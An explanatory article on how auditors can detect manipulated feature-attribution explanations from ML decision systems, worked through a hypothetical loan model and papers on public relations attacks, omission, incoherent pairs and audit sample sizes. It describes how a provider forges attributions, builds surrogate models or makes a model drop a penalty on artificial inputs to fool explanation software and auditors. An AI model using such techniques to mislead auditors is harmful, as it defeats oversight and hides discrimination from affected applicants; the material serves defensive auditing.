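# Detecting manipulated explanations by comparing the explanations of neighbouring data points

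## What a manipulated explanation is and what an auditor can compare

Banks and employers use machine-learning models to make decisions about applicants, and some also send each applicant an explanation of which facts about them counted and how much. The applicant usually cannot see the model. The provider, who runs the model, controls both the decision and the explanation, and can send an explanation that hides what the decision depended on. An auditor, such as a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their explanations, can try to catch this with a neighbour check, which means collecting the explanations of several similar cases and looking for inconsistencies between them.

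Most of the explanations discussed here are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one decision. The number is positive if the feature pushed the model's output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

### A loan model and its attributions

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on income, tenure (time in the present job) and group, which is 1 for members of a legally protected group and 0 for everyone else. Income and tenure are in arbitrary units. The score is 2 × income + tenure − 3 × group, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 4. Attributions need a baseline to compare an applicant with, and the lender uses an applicant with income 1, tenure 1 and group 0, written (1, 1, 0), whose score is 3.

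Applicant A is (2, 2, 0) and scores 6. Compared with the baseline, A's extra unit of income adds 2 points, the extra unit of tenure adds 1, and the group is the same, so A's attributions are (2, 1, 0). Applicant B is (2, 2, 1), with the same income and tenure as A but in the other group. B scores 3, with attributions (2, 1, −3), and the lender refuses the loan.

Both sets of numbers add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's score: 3 for A, 0 for B. This is the sum rule. For a model *f*, an applicant *x*, a baseline *x′* and an attribution φᵢ for each feature *i*, it reads

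$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls the property local accuracy; other authors call it completeness or efficiency. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats it as the closest thing the field has to a shared goal, though some popular methods do not satisfy it.

The attributions depend on the baseline. If the lender had compared everyone with (1, 1, 1), whose score is 0, B's attributions would have been (2, 1, 0) and A's (2, 1, 3). The lender could then have told B, with correct arithmetic, that group contributed nothing to the refusal. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs. For the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) splits the credit equally, and the baseline (1, 0) gives all of it to the second input. An auditor therefore has to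 know that the provider used the same baseline for two explanations before comparing them.

Three ways of computing attributions recur in the research on manipulation.

Gradients are the oldest of them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explained image classifiers by taking the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score moves when that pixel changes a little. In a linear model the derivative is the weight, so the loan model has the gradient (2, 1, −3) for every applicant, including A. These numbers add up to 0, but A's score is 3 points above the baseline, so gradients do not satisfy the sum rule in general.

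*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works without access to the model's internals. LIME makes variants of the input by switching off parts of it, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each variant. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings can break the sum rule.

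SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how far the output moves at each step. For B, in the order income, tenure, group, the score goes from 3 to 5 to 6 and back to 3, so the steps are +2, +1 and −3. In a model where features interact, the steps depend on the order, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

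$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *d* features, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order. Lundberg and Lee fill in the missing features with averages over the data, while the loan example uses a single baseline applicant. For linear models with independent features, each feature's attribution is then its weight times its distance from its average. (Their printed corollary sets the constant term to the model's intercept, which is 0 in the loan model, but the sum rule holds only if the constant term is the baseline's score, 3.) An exact calculation takes 2^*d* evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features,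 so for most models the software uses sampling instead. Like LIME, it then runs the model on mixtures of real and filled-in values that may not resemble any actual person.

### The forged letter

Suppose the lender wants to hide its use of group. If it only deletes the −3 from B's explanation, it leaves (2, 1, 0). These values add up to 3 instead of the 0 that the sum rule requires, and anyone who knows B's score and the baseline's will notice. To keep the sum at 0, the lender moves the −3 to tenure.

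| Applicant | Income, tenure, group | Score | Decision | Honest attributions | Reported attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | none (comparison only) | (0, 0, 0) | none |
| A | (2, 2, 0) | 6 | approved | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| B | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | refused | (2, 1, −3) | (2, −2, 0) |

B learns that a longer tenure counted against the application. That may seem odd, but B can't call anything in the letter false, because the numbers add up and the refusal follows from them. B would have to compare the letter with A's to see the problem, which is that the same tenure counted +1 for A and −2 for B.

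An explanation is manipulated when somebody changes the model, the explanation method or the report to misrepresent what the decision depends on. The lender's forgery is an omission because it shows no influence for a feature that affects decisions.

Providers have several reasons to manipulate explanations. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) separates legal reasons from strategic ones. The law may forbid decisions based on certain features, so that admitting their use invites prosecution. The provider may also want to keep a business secret from competitors, stop applicants from gaming a feature, or avoid bad press. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) gives the example of an insurer in a country that bars the use of health records, which predict applicants' costs very well. Another of its examples is a bank employee who turns down a customer out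 of dislike and blames the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a company that screens job applications by machine. The company gains from looking fair, and it can manipulate the explanations because it controls both the model and the set-up of the explanation software.

### Where the manipulation happens

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematic survey of attacks on explanations, sorts them by whether the attacker changes the input, the model, or the whole system that delivers decisions and explanations.

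An attacker can alter an input slightly so that its explanation changes but the decision stays the same. This achieves little against the loan model, because a small change in income or tenure changes the attributions by a similarly small amount. In deep networks, a small change to the input can change the attributions much more. The attacker may well be an outsider, since a provider has easier ways to manipulate explanations.

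A provider can train or adjust a model so that a standard explanation method, run as intended, returns a harmless-looking explanation. The altered model must still pass ordinary tests. Noppel and Wressnegger give two versions of this constraint: the model must be almost as accurate as an untampered one, or it must make almost the same decisions, including mistakes. An auditor who reruns the explanation software on this model gets the same misleading output as everyone else.

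The remaining possibility is to leave the model unchanged and alter the explanation sent to the user. Schneider and colleagues did this crudely, by replacing the attributions of chosen features with zero. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a subtler method, the public relations attack. The provider makes the decision with its real model, then builds and explains a second model that uses only permitted features and needs to give the same result only for this applicant. For B, the second model could be 2 × income − 2 × tenure + 3. This formula has no group term, gives 3 for both the baseline applicant and B, and has exactly (2, −2, 0) as its honest attributions for B. The forged letter is thus a correct explanation of a model that the lender does not use. Because the real model still makes every decision, testing accuracy does not reveal the manipulation.

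### What the auditor can reach

How much of this an auditor can uncover depends on access, and three levels matter for neighbour checks.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor has only reported decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg assume the auditor has a random sample of cases from the population, with the decision and explanation for each. They consider this realistic because providers tend to disclose as little as they can. The auditor cannot choose the cases, and so can compare A with B only if both letters happen to be in the sample.

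An auditor who can query a system freely can submit made-up cases. For example, they can take B's file, change group from 1 to 0, and see whether the decision changes. *XAudit* (2022) is a theoretical study of this kind of audit, in which the auditor chooses the points to submit and receives a decision and an explanation for each. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least the right to query. Past records let an auditor judge only past behaviour, while queries also let them test situations that have not yet come up, even before the provider deploys the system.

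With full access to the parameters, the auditor of the loan model can read the −3 directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) includes in this level of access the model's weights, internal activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain it. Neighbour checks are then mostly unnecessary, because the auditor can compute honest attributions and compare them with the reported ones. The auditor still has to establish that the model being audited is the one that made the decisions.

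The term "black-box access" is commonly used for both of the two lower levels. Casper and colleagues, and Cen and Alur, use it for an auditor who may design queries. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who holds only inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, which also describes someone who has only old letters and cannot send queries.

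### Four comparisons under one name

"Consistency" is a worse offender, since authors use the word for at least four different checks. (Lundberg and Lee use it for something else again, a rule about how attributions may change when the model changes.)

One check is to compare the two applicants' explanations with each other. Tenure is 2 for both applicants, but its share is +1 in one letter and −2 in the other. Honest explanations of a linear model with a single baseline would give tenure the same share in both letters. The shares can honestly differ if the model counts tenure differently for different groups, so the auditor needs to know how much honest explanations of neighbours differ. The honest explanations of A and B, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −3), are a distance of 3 apart, and so are the reported ones, (2, 1, 0) and (2, −2, 0). A check of total distance alone cannot tell the honest lender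 from the dishonest one, so the auditor also has to notice that the reported explanations differ in tenure, on which the applicants are equal.

Much of the literature on comparing explanations is about stability and does not consider a dishonest provider. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), for example, proposes a score for how similar explanations are across inputs with the same label. Noppel and Wressnegger collect stricter requirements, such as that the distance between two explanations never exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Some of these requirements apply only to inputs that receive the same decision, which rules out comparing A with B.

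Another check compares explanation with decision, and for this the auditor does not need A's explanation. A and B are equal in every permitted feature, but the lender approved A and refused B, and B's letter gives group no influence. This makes them an incoherent pair. Schneider and colleagues use such pairs in a proof about when an auditor can detect omission. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a broader version, in which an explanation is a simple rule meant to hold in a region around the applicant, and they ask how often the rule gives the wrong decision for other people in that region. Shapley attributions come with no such region, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave them out of their framework. B's letter can still be read as the rule 2 × income − 2 × tenure + 3, which gives A a score of 3 and a refusal, although the lender approved A.

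The auditor can also compare the reported explanations with those of reference models, which the auditor trains to imitate the provider's decisions. In the loan case, the auditor would train several such models on past applications, with group included, and the lender's decisions, then compute honest attributions for B from each. If tenure comes out positive and group negative every time, the lender's (2, −2, 0) is an outlier. Schneider and colleagues, who proposed this check, train several models because no imitation is exact. The spread among the imitations indicates how much disagreement imperfect copying alone produces.

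The last of the four comparisons is meant to detect a manipulated model. It compares the model's outputs on real points with its outputs on synthetic neighbours, and it needs free queries. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, so a provider can build a model that applies the group penalty to real applicants but drops it whenever an input looks artificial. The explanation software then finds no effect of group, although nobody has altered the report. An auditor can test for this by making near-copies of real applicants. B scores 3, and a copy of B with an income of 2.01 should score 3.02. If the model treats the copy as artificial, it drops the penalty and the copy scores 6.02.

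## What contradictory explanations can prove

Le Merrer and Trédan compare the dishonest provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He cannot admit this, so he gives each person another reason they are likely to accept, such as their white shoes. The person turned away cannot check this reason unless they see somebody else walk in wearing white shoes.

### Why one explanation is never enough

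Le Merrer and Trédan split each input *x* into permitted features *x*ₗ and forbidden features *x*_d. For the loan model, income and tenure are permitted and group is forbidden. "Forbidden" covers anything the provider does not want to mention, whether or not a law bans it. A classifier *C*, which turns each input into a yes or a no, is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes a decision:

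$$C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d') \quad \text{for all } x_l,\ x_d,\ x_d'$$

Every other classifier counts as discriminatory, even if the forbidden features make a difference to only one applicant.

In this model, an explanation is a statement about the applicant that implies the decision, so anyone who fits the statement gets the same result. Applicants can check whether the statement is true of them and agrees with the decision they received, but not whether it leads to the same decision for other people. The public relations attack exploits this.

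The attack needs a legitimate classifier that gives the applicant the decision they really got, and one always exists. For B, it could be a classifier that ignores group, refuses everyone with exactly B's income and tenure, and approves everyone else. A single decision with its explanation could therefore have come from a legitimate provider, so no test of that one letter can tell the two providers apart. Half of all legitimate classifiers would work, because each can be paired with its opposite, which reverses every decision, and exactly one of each pair refuses B.

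A classifier that singles out one person would lead to an odd letter ("because it is specifically you", as Le Merrer and Trédan put it). They give a more believable construction for decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of tests. The provider deletes every test of a forbidden feature and reconnects the tree along the branch that the applicant took. In the loan model, the lender can do the equivalent by fixing group at B's value, 1, which leaves the formula 2 × income + tenure − 3. This formula gives B the correct score of 3 and honest attributions of (2, 1, 0), the same as in A's letter, because using it is equivalent to measuring B against the baseline (1, 1, 1). The lender might not mention that the baselines differ.

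### Incoherent pairs

A legitimate classifier cannot, by definition, produce an incoherent pair such as A and B, who differ only in group but received different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove the converse, that every discriminatory classifier has at least one incoherent pair. If *C* has no incoherent pairs, changing an applicant's group to 0 never changes the decision. *C* therefore makes the same decisions as a second classifier that treats every applicant as if their group were 0 and then applies *C*. This second classifier uses only permitted features, so *C* is legitimate.

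An auditor who tests every possible input will therefore catch any discriminatory classifier. This is of little practical use, because twenty yes-or-no features already allow more than a million inputs. The proof also doesn't show where the pair is. It may consist of combinations of features that no real applicant has, and an auditor who only collects letters would then never find it.

For the same reasons, failing to find an incoherent pair does not prove that there is none. Such pairs are rarer when the model discriminates less. If the same applicants are scored twice, once as members of each group, let *p* be the approval rate in the favoured group and α the other group's approval rate divided by *p*. When belonging to the penalised group never helps anyone, Le Merrer and Trédan's formula for the share of incoherent pairs reduces to *p*(1 − α). With half of the favoured group approved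 and α at 0.8, the threshold in a well-known US guideline on employment discrimination, one matched pair in ten is incoherent. With α at 0.98, it is one in a hundred. Incoherent pairs were also uncommon in their trial on German credit records. A lender with no incoherent pairs may still discriminate, for instance by using a postcode that closely tracks group, and if postcode is a permitted feature, the classifier is legitimate by definition.

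An incoherent pair proves less than Le Merrer and Trédan's wording suggests. They state that only a model behind a public relations attack can have such pairs, but their proof establishes only that the model uses forbidden features. A lender who openly told B that group membership had counted −3 would produce the same pair without lying to anyone. The auditor can call the explanation false only if the lender claimed in it that the permitted features were enough to determine the decision. Rewording that claim would not make it true, because A has the same income and tenure as B and was approved, which refutes even a rule limited to people with exactly B's figures.

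Two practical conditions must also hold. First, the auditor must know every feature that the model uses. If the lender also considers savings, and A has more, then A and B are not a pair. Le Merrer and Trédan raise this problem for social networks, citing a study that found up to 893 features in Facebook's advertising system alone. Second, the same model must have made both decisions. A lender who retrained its model between the two applications, or who decides borderline cases at random, can treat equal applicants differently without considering group.

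### Lies that stay consistent

Incoherent pairs expose a provider whose statements don't fit its decisions, but Schneider and colleagues prove that a provider can also lie without any incoherence. Suppose a provider runs an image classifier and swaps the labels, so that it reports every cat as a dog, with an explanation for "dog", and every dog as a cat. If another provider honestly trained a model on data with the labels the other way round, its truthful reports would be identical to the first provider's lies for every image. An auditor who sees only the reports cannot tell the two providers apart, however many reports they collect, whereas someone who knows what a cat looks like can see from a single report that the labels are swapped.

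The theorem is about false decisions. It matters less in lending, where B knows whether the money arrived, than in cases where the recipient can't observe the true output. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a doctor who replaces the treatment recommended by a model with one that takes less effort, and tells the patient only about the replacement.

They add that a similar theorem might hold for false explanations, for example if the provider reverses the sign of every attribution, but they don't prove it. The claim seems to hold only if the auditor doesn't know which sign stands for approval. An auditor who knows this and can see the scores would notice that A's reversed letter, (−2, −1, 0), adds up to −3 although A's score is 3 points above the baseline. If the lender kept the scores secret, the auditor could still notice that higher incomes go with more approvals, while income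 counts against approval in every letter to an above-baseline earner.

*XAudit* describes a more complete deception, in which the provider uses a different model from its real one to produce all the decisions and explanations it gives the auditor. No auditor can detect this from the answers. The paper suggests that the provider give its real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

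Exposing any of these lies takes knowledge from outside the reports. Two later papers look at what kind of knowledge works in fairness audits, which compare decisions without explanations. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor has some idea of how an honest model would behave, perhaps from a public dataset. Public knowledge is not enough, because a provider with the same information can answer from a model that both meets the auditor's expectations and looks fair, if such a model exists.

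*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes hiding a few verification queries, called canaries, among the ordinary ones. To shrink the gap between two groups' approval rates from *d* to ε, a provider has to falsify at least (*d* − ε)*n* answers, where *n* is the size of the smaller group in the audit. If that group has 200 members, cutting the gap from 20 percentage points to 5 takes at least 30 false answers. Any of these may be an answer to a canary, unless the provider recognises the canaries and answers them truthfully. In the loan case, B's refused application could serve as a canary. The auditor submits B's data among many other files, and if the lender answers "approved", it contradicts the decision it sent to B.

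### When an omission can be detected

Schneider and colleagues' other theorem covers omission, where the provider always reports zero influence for certain feature values, such as both values of group. According to the theorem, the auditor can detect this if two inputs receive different decisions and differ only in one feature, and both of its values are among those always reported as having zero influence. That feature must have caused the change in decision, although both explanations give it zero influence. A and B meet this condition.

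The two inputs must differ in only one feature, whereas an incoherent pair may differ in several forbidden ones. An auditor who can submit queries can use an incoherent pair to find two inputs that differ in only one. Starting from the first person's file, they change the forbidden features to the second person's values one at a time. The decision has to flip at some step, and the files just before and after that step differ in a single feature. Without queries, the auditor needs such a pair to be among the collected cases. Schneider and colleagues note that it may not exist, and that collecting more data improves the odds of finding one.

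However, the argument has a gap. An honest explanation can give a feature that matters an attribution of zero. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this for individual inputs, such as A, who belongs to the same group as the baseline applicant, so group contributes nothing to A's score. But the theorem requires the two zeros to be incompatible with honest explanations, and for Shapley values they aren't.

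The forged letter to B is itself a counterexample. Imagine an honest lender with a different model:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + \text{tenure} + \text{group} \times (9 - 6 \times \text{tenure})$$

Here, belonging to the group adds 3 points for applicants with a tenure of 1 and subtracts 3 for those with a tenure of 2. The baseline applicant still scores 3, A scores 6 and B scores 3, so the decisions are the same as before. B's Shapley values are each feature's average contribution when the features are switched from the baseline's values to B's in every order. If group is switched before tenure, group adds 3 and tenure then subtracts 5. If tenure is switched first, it adds 1 and group then subtracts 3. The averages are 0 for group and −2 for tenure, and income adds 2 in any order. The honest letter to B is therefore (2, −2, 0), the same as the one the dishonest lender forged.

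The two letters and decisions alone are not enough to distinguish the forger from a lender who ran a standard method correctly. In both cases, B was denied the loan because of their group. The forger hid this deliberately, while the honest lender's method averaged it out.

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature, even though the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. Many of the mixed inputs that SHAP evaluates lie off the ring, and the researchers chose the function's values there so that the contributions cancel out.

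Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove when a SHAP value of zero can be trusted. They consider all combinations of the values that the features take individually, including combinations that never occur in the data. A feature's SHAP value is zero for all of these combinations if and only if the function does not depend on the feature anywhere among them. With this change, the omission theorem holds for Shapley values, as long as the auditor also gets explanations for the artificial combinations.

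Suppose there is a single baseline applicant, and the lender reports zero for group to an applicant with (1, 1, 1). This applicant differs from the baseline only in group, so if the zero is true, both have the same score. For (2, 1, 1), the attribution of group is the average of the effect of switching group at an income of 1, which is zero if the first report is true, and the effect of switching it at an income of 2. If the average is also zero, the second effect must be zero too. The same reasoning applies to (1, 2, 1) and then to B, who is (2, 2, 1). If all four zeros were true, A and B would have the same score. But the lender approved one and refused the other, so at least one of the four reports cannot be a true Shapley value.

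The honest lender with the unusual model would pass this test, because it would report +3 for group to the applicant with (1, 1, 1). The forger would have to lie in that letter too, because group lowers this applicant's score by 3 points. But the number of letters doubles with every additional feature, and is more than half a million for 20 features. Most of them would concern made-up applicants, so the auditor must be able to choose its queries freely.

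What A's approval proves about B's letter therefore depends on what the lender committed itself to.

| What the lender tells B | Does A's approval refute it? |
|---|---|
| "We do not use group." | Yes |
| "We refuse everyone with your income and tenure." | Yes |
| "We would also have refused you if you had belonged to the other group." | Yes, because A is that applicant |
| "The Shapley value of group is 0 in your case." | Only if the lender also reports 0 for the other combinations |
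| "Your tenure was the main reason." | No, because the lender hasn't said how it measures reasons |

### Honest explanations that contradict each other

Even a false explanation may not be intended to deceive. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) studies explanations that name a few of an applicant's features as sufficient for the decision. Checking such a claim against every possible input is computationally hard, so some software checks it only against a sample of cases.

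Suppose the sample contains two people. The lender refused one, who has a low income and a short tenure, and approved the other, who has a high income and a long tenure. Within this sample, a low income is sufficient for refusal and a long tenure is sufficient for approval. If someone with a low income and a long tenure then applies, the first explanation implies refusal and the second implies approval. At least one of them must be wrong, although the lender computed both in good faith.

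Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method based on samples can always avoid contradictory explanations if it gives every applicant an explanation, uses only the applicant's own features and includes nothing unnecessary. Contradictions are avoidable if the explanations may be longer than necessary. So when two of a provider's explanations contradict each other, it may be because the provider kept them short.

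A lender could use this as an excuse for B's letter if A was missing from its sample. If the sample included both A and B, the excuse fails, because it contained someone with B's income and tenure whom the lender approved. An auditor who has found a false explanation like this should therefore ask which cases the provider used to compute it.

Attributions give the provider even more freedom to choose an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Explanation methods rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same person and model. An auditor can test whether an explanation is consistent with the decisions, but usually can't show that another would be more correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that auditors who can query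 the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

This is good advice on the question of discrimination. The definition of an incoherent pair does not mention explanations, so A and B could make their case with their application files and the two decisions. They need the letters only if they also want to show that the lender misled them.

### Proof and suspicion

If the feature list is complete and one unchanged model made both decisions, A and B can prove that the lender's decisions depend on group. They can prove that an explanation is false only if the lender also made one of the claims that A's approval refutes. Neither finding proves intent. To prove that, an auditor would have to look at how the lender produced the letters.

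The sum rule can also provide proof when applicants aren't similar. If the lender uses one baseline and one cut-off for everybody, the totals of applicants' attributions rank them in the same order as their scores. Nobody can then be refused while somebody with a lower or equal total is approved. This check would catch the lender who fixes group at each applicant's own value and so sends (2, 1, 0) to both A and B, because their totals are equal but their decisions are opposite. Either one of the letters is wrong or the lender switched baselines. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention a related check by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, which tests whether people with identical explanations receive identical decisions. The forged letter (2, −2, 0) passes both checks, since its total is correct and it differs from A's letter.

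The other signs of manipulation are only grounds for suspicion. Tenure counting +1 for A and −2 for B looks strange, but the honest lender with the unusual model would report the same numbers. A large distance between two neighbours' attributions, or a letter that stands out against reference models, can also have an innocent cause. Schneider and colleagues' ConsistencyChecker, which makes the comparison with reference models, returns a probability that depends on how well the auditor's models imitate the provider's. Findings like these are good reasons to collect more cases or demand more access.

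Passing the checks doesn't prove that a provider is honest either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's check compares each explanation with the decisions in the region it covers, and they regard it as necessary but not sufficient for trust. A provider could shrink the region until it contains only the applicant. The explanation "refused" would then always be accurate but give the applicant no new information.

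Manipulation also does not always produce contradictory explanations. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard manipulation, where a developer edits a model's parameters by hand, from soft manipulation, where the developer searches through many models and discloses only its favourite. An auditor with the training data and code can discover hard manipulation but not soft manipulation, because rerunning the disclosed code produces the disclosed model. That model's explanations can be truthful, and comparing them with each other will not reveal which models the developer rejected.

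## How many points a check needs

The auditor can expose the lender by comparing A and B because it holds both of their letters. If the auditor collects letters at random, most applicants will have no close neighbour in the collection, and it may have to be very large before any comparison is possible.

### Explanations that repeat

The required number is easiest to work out when many people receive the same explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two properties that an auditor can measure in this case. Consistency means that people given the same explanation get the same decision. Sufficiency means that everyone an explanation fits gets the same decision, including people who were given a different explanation.

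Suppose the lender writes "refused because your income is below 2". To measure consistency, the auditor compares the recipient with everyone else who received that sentence. To measure sufficiency, the auditor compares them with everyone whose income is below 2, including people whose letters mention only tenure. For a person *x* with decision *f(x)* and explanation *e(x)*, and another person *x′* drawn at random from the population, the two measures are

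$$m^c(x) = \Pr[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)]$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x']$$

The provider's overall consistency score is the average over all *x*. If the only decisions are approval and refusal, this score can't fall below 0.5, and explanations unrelated to the decisions can score higher. Such explanations would score 0.68 at a lender that approves 80% of applicants.

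To estimate either score from *n* cases, the auditor takes each case in turn, finds the others that match its explanation, and records the share of them with the same decision. A case without a match counts as 0. The estimate is the average of these values:

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[N_i > 1]\,\frac{S_i - 1}{N_i - 1}$$

*N*ᵢ is the number of cases that match the explanation of case *i*, including *i* itself, and *S*ᵢ is the number of those that have the same decision as *i*. If the provider is perfectly consistent, every matched case contributes 1, so the estimate is the fraction of cases that have a match.

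Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

$$\frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, e^{-(n-1)\,q(\pi)}\Big)^2$$

Here *p(π)* is the share of people who receive explanation *π*, and *q(π)* is the share whom it fits. For consistency, the two are equal. The first term reflects random variation in the sample and shrinks quickly as *n* grows. The second reflects explanations with no match in the sample, and it can stay large until *n* is comparable to the number of different explanations.

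The estimator was tested on decision trees trained on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting from census records whether somebody earns more than $50,000. Each tree served as both model and explanation. People who end up at the same leaf, or endpoint, of the tree get the same explanation and the same decision, so the true scores are 1. For a tree with 64 leaves, a very small number of cases was enough for an accurate estimate. With 2,048 leaves, the estimator needed about 4,300 cases to reach even 0.9.

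Simple counting gives nearly the same number. If *K* explanations are equally common, each of *n* cases has a match with probability about 1 − e^(−*n*/*K*). This reaches 0.9 when *n* is 2.3 times *K*, which is about 4,700 cases for 2,048 leaves. A guarantee requires more cases. The error bound implies that about 8,000 keep the typical error below 0.1, however unevenly people are spread over the leaves. Dasgupta and colleagues' own simplified version of the bound requires about 14 million.

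### Explanations that never repeat

If every explanation is different, the auditor never finds a match. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no other estimator can solve this problem. Suppose half of the people in an infinite population are approved. One provider gives everybody a unique explanation, so its consistency is 1. Another gives each approved person the same explanation as one refused person, with a different explanation for each pair, so its consistency is 0.5, the lowest possible. A finite random sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the auditor sees only different explanations from either provider.

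One of their experiments shows the same effect. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and explained its decisions by highlighting words. On samples of 1,000 reviews, highlighting the most heavily weighted word scored 0.69 for consistency, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. Highlighting the whole review scored 0 because no two explanations matched, although its true score is 1.

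SHAP has this problem too. By the sum rule, two people with identical attributions have the same model output and therefore the same decision, so honest SHAP explanations are perfectly consistent. But an attribution is a list of long decimals, so hardly any two people have the same one. The estimate of 0.02 on the Adult data therefore shows only that there were almost no matches.

Rounding the attributions creates matches. Dasgupta and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on six datasets, four of which appear here.

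| Data | Unrounded | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Forest cover | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Chess | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Rounding removes the guarantee that came from the sum rule. Two people whose attributions agree after rounding down to one decimal can still differ by almost 0.1 on each feature. Adult has 14 features, so their totals can differ by almost 1.4, which may be enough for opposite decisions. An auditor who finds identical rounded letters with opposite decisions therefore hasn't necessarily caught a lie. If the unrounded numbers are available, checking whether the totals rank applicants in the order of their decisions is better because it needs no matches.

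Explanations that state when they apply are easier to check. Anchors explains a decision with a rule, such as "no capital gains and at most this level of education", and cases that meet the rule should nearly always get the same decision. For one man in the Adult data, a strict setting of Anchors produced a rule that was the explanation for only 53 test cases but applied to 1,690, and 98% of those had the same predicted income bracket as he did. A looser setting gave the auditor more cases to test but a less accurate rule, which applied to 7,438 cases and was right for 95% of them.

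### Rules that cover a region

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this trade-off for explanations that consist of a region *R*ₓ around a person and a simple rule *g*ₓ that predicts decisions inside it. For Anchors, the region is a box and the rule predicts the same decision for everybody in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret gradients as a linear rule that holds in a small ball around the person, and treat LIME similarly.

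The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x) = \Pr[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x]$$

The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 20%, and wants to know what share of all explanations have a local loss of at least γ. The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one person in a thousand, the auditor needs a thousand random cases, on average, to get one inside it.

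The auditor can tolerate a small relative error ε₁ in the threshold and a small error ε₂ in the final share. Let ε be the larger of the two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor and every small λ, there is a provider whom the auditor misjudges with a probability of at least one third if it has no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

cases, where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. They also give a method that succeeds with roughly

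$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. The auditor sets some letters aside for checking and uses all other cases as potential neighbours. For each letter with enough neighbours in its region, it counts how often the rule is wrong, and then reports the share of letters above the threshold. For small tolerances, both formulas grow in proportion to 1/λ.

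The lower bound is harder to prove, because an auditor with only a few neighbours per region might still learn something by combining many regions. Suppose the auditor has one neighbour in each region and sets the threshold at 15%. At one lender, the rule is wrong for 10% of people in half of the regions and for 30% in the other half. At another, it is wrong for 20% in every region. On average, one neighbour in five contradicts the rule at both lenders, so the auditor can't distinguish the lenders, even though the error rate is above the threshold for half of the first lender's explanations and all of the second's.

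Two neighbours per region would reveal the difference, because contradictions would come in pairs more often at the first lender. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore choose the error rates more carefully. In a small version of their construction, the first lender's regions have error rates of 5, 15, 25 and 35% in equal numbers, while the second's have rates of about 4, 20, 20 and 36%. The two lists have the same average, average square and average cube, so even three neighbours per region don't reveal the difference. Yet with a threshold of 18%, half of the first lender's explanations fail, compared with three quarters of the second's. Hiding a smaller difference requires longer lists. For tolerances of 1%, each list has 24 rates, and the auditor can't distinguish the lenders until at least 24 of its cases fall into the same region.

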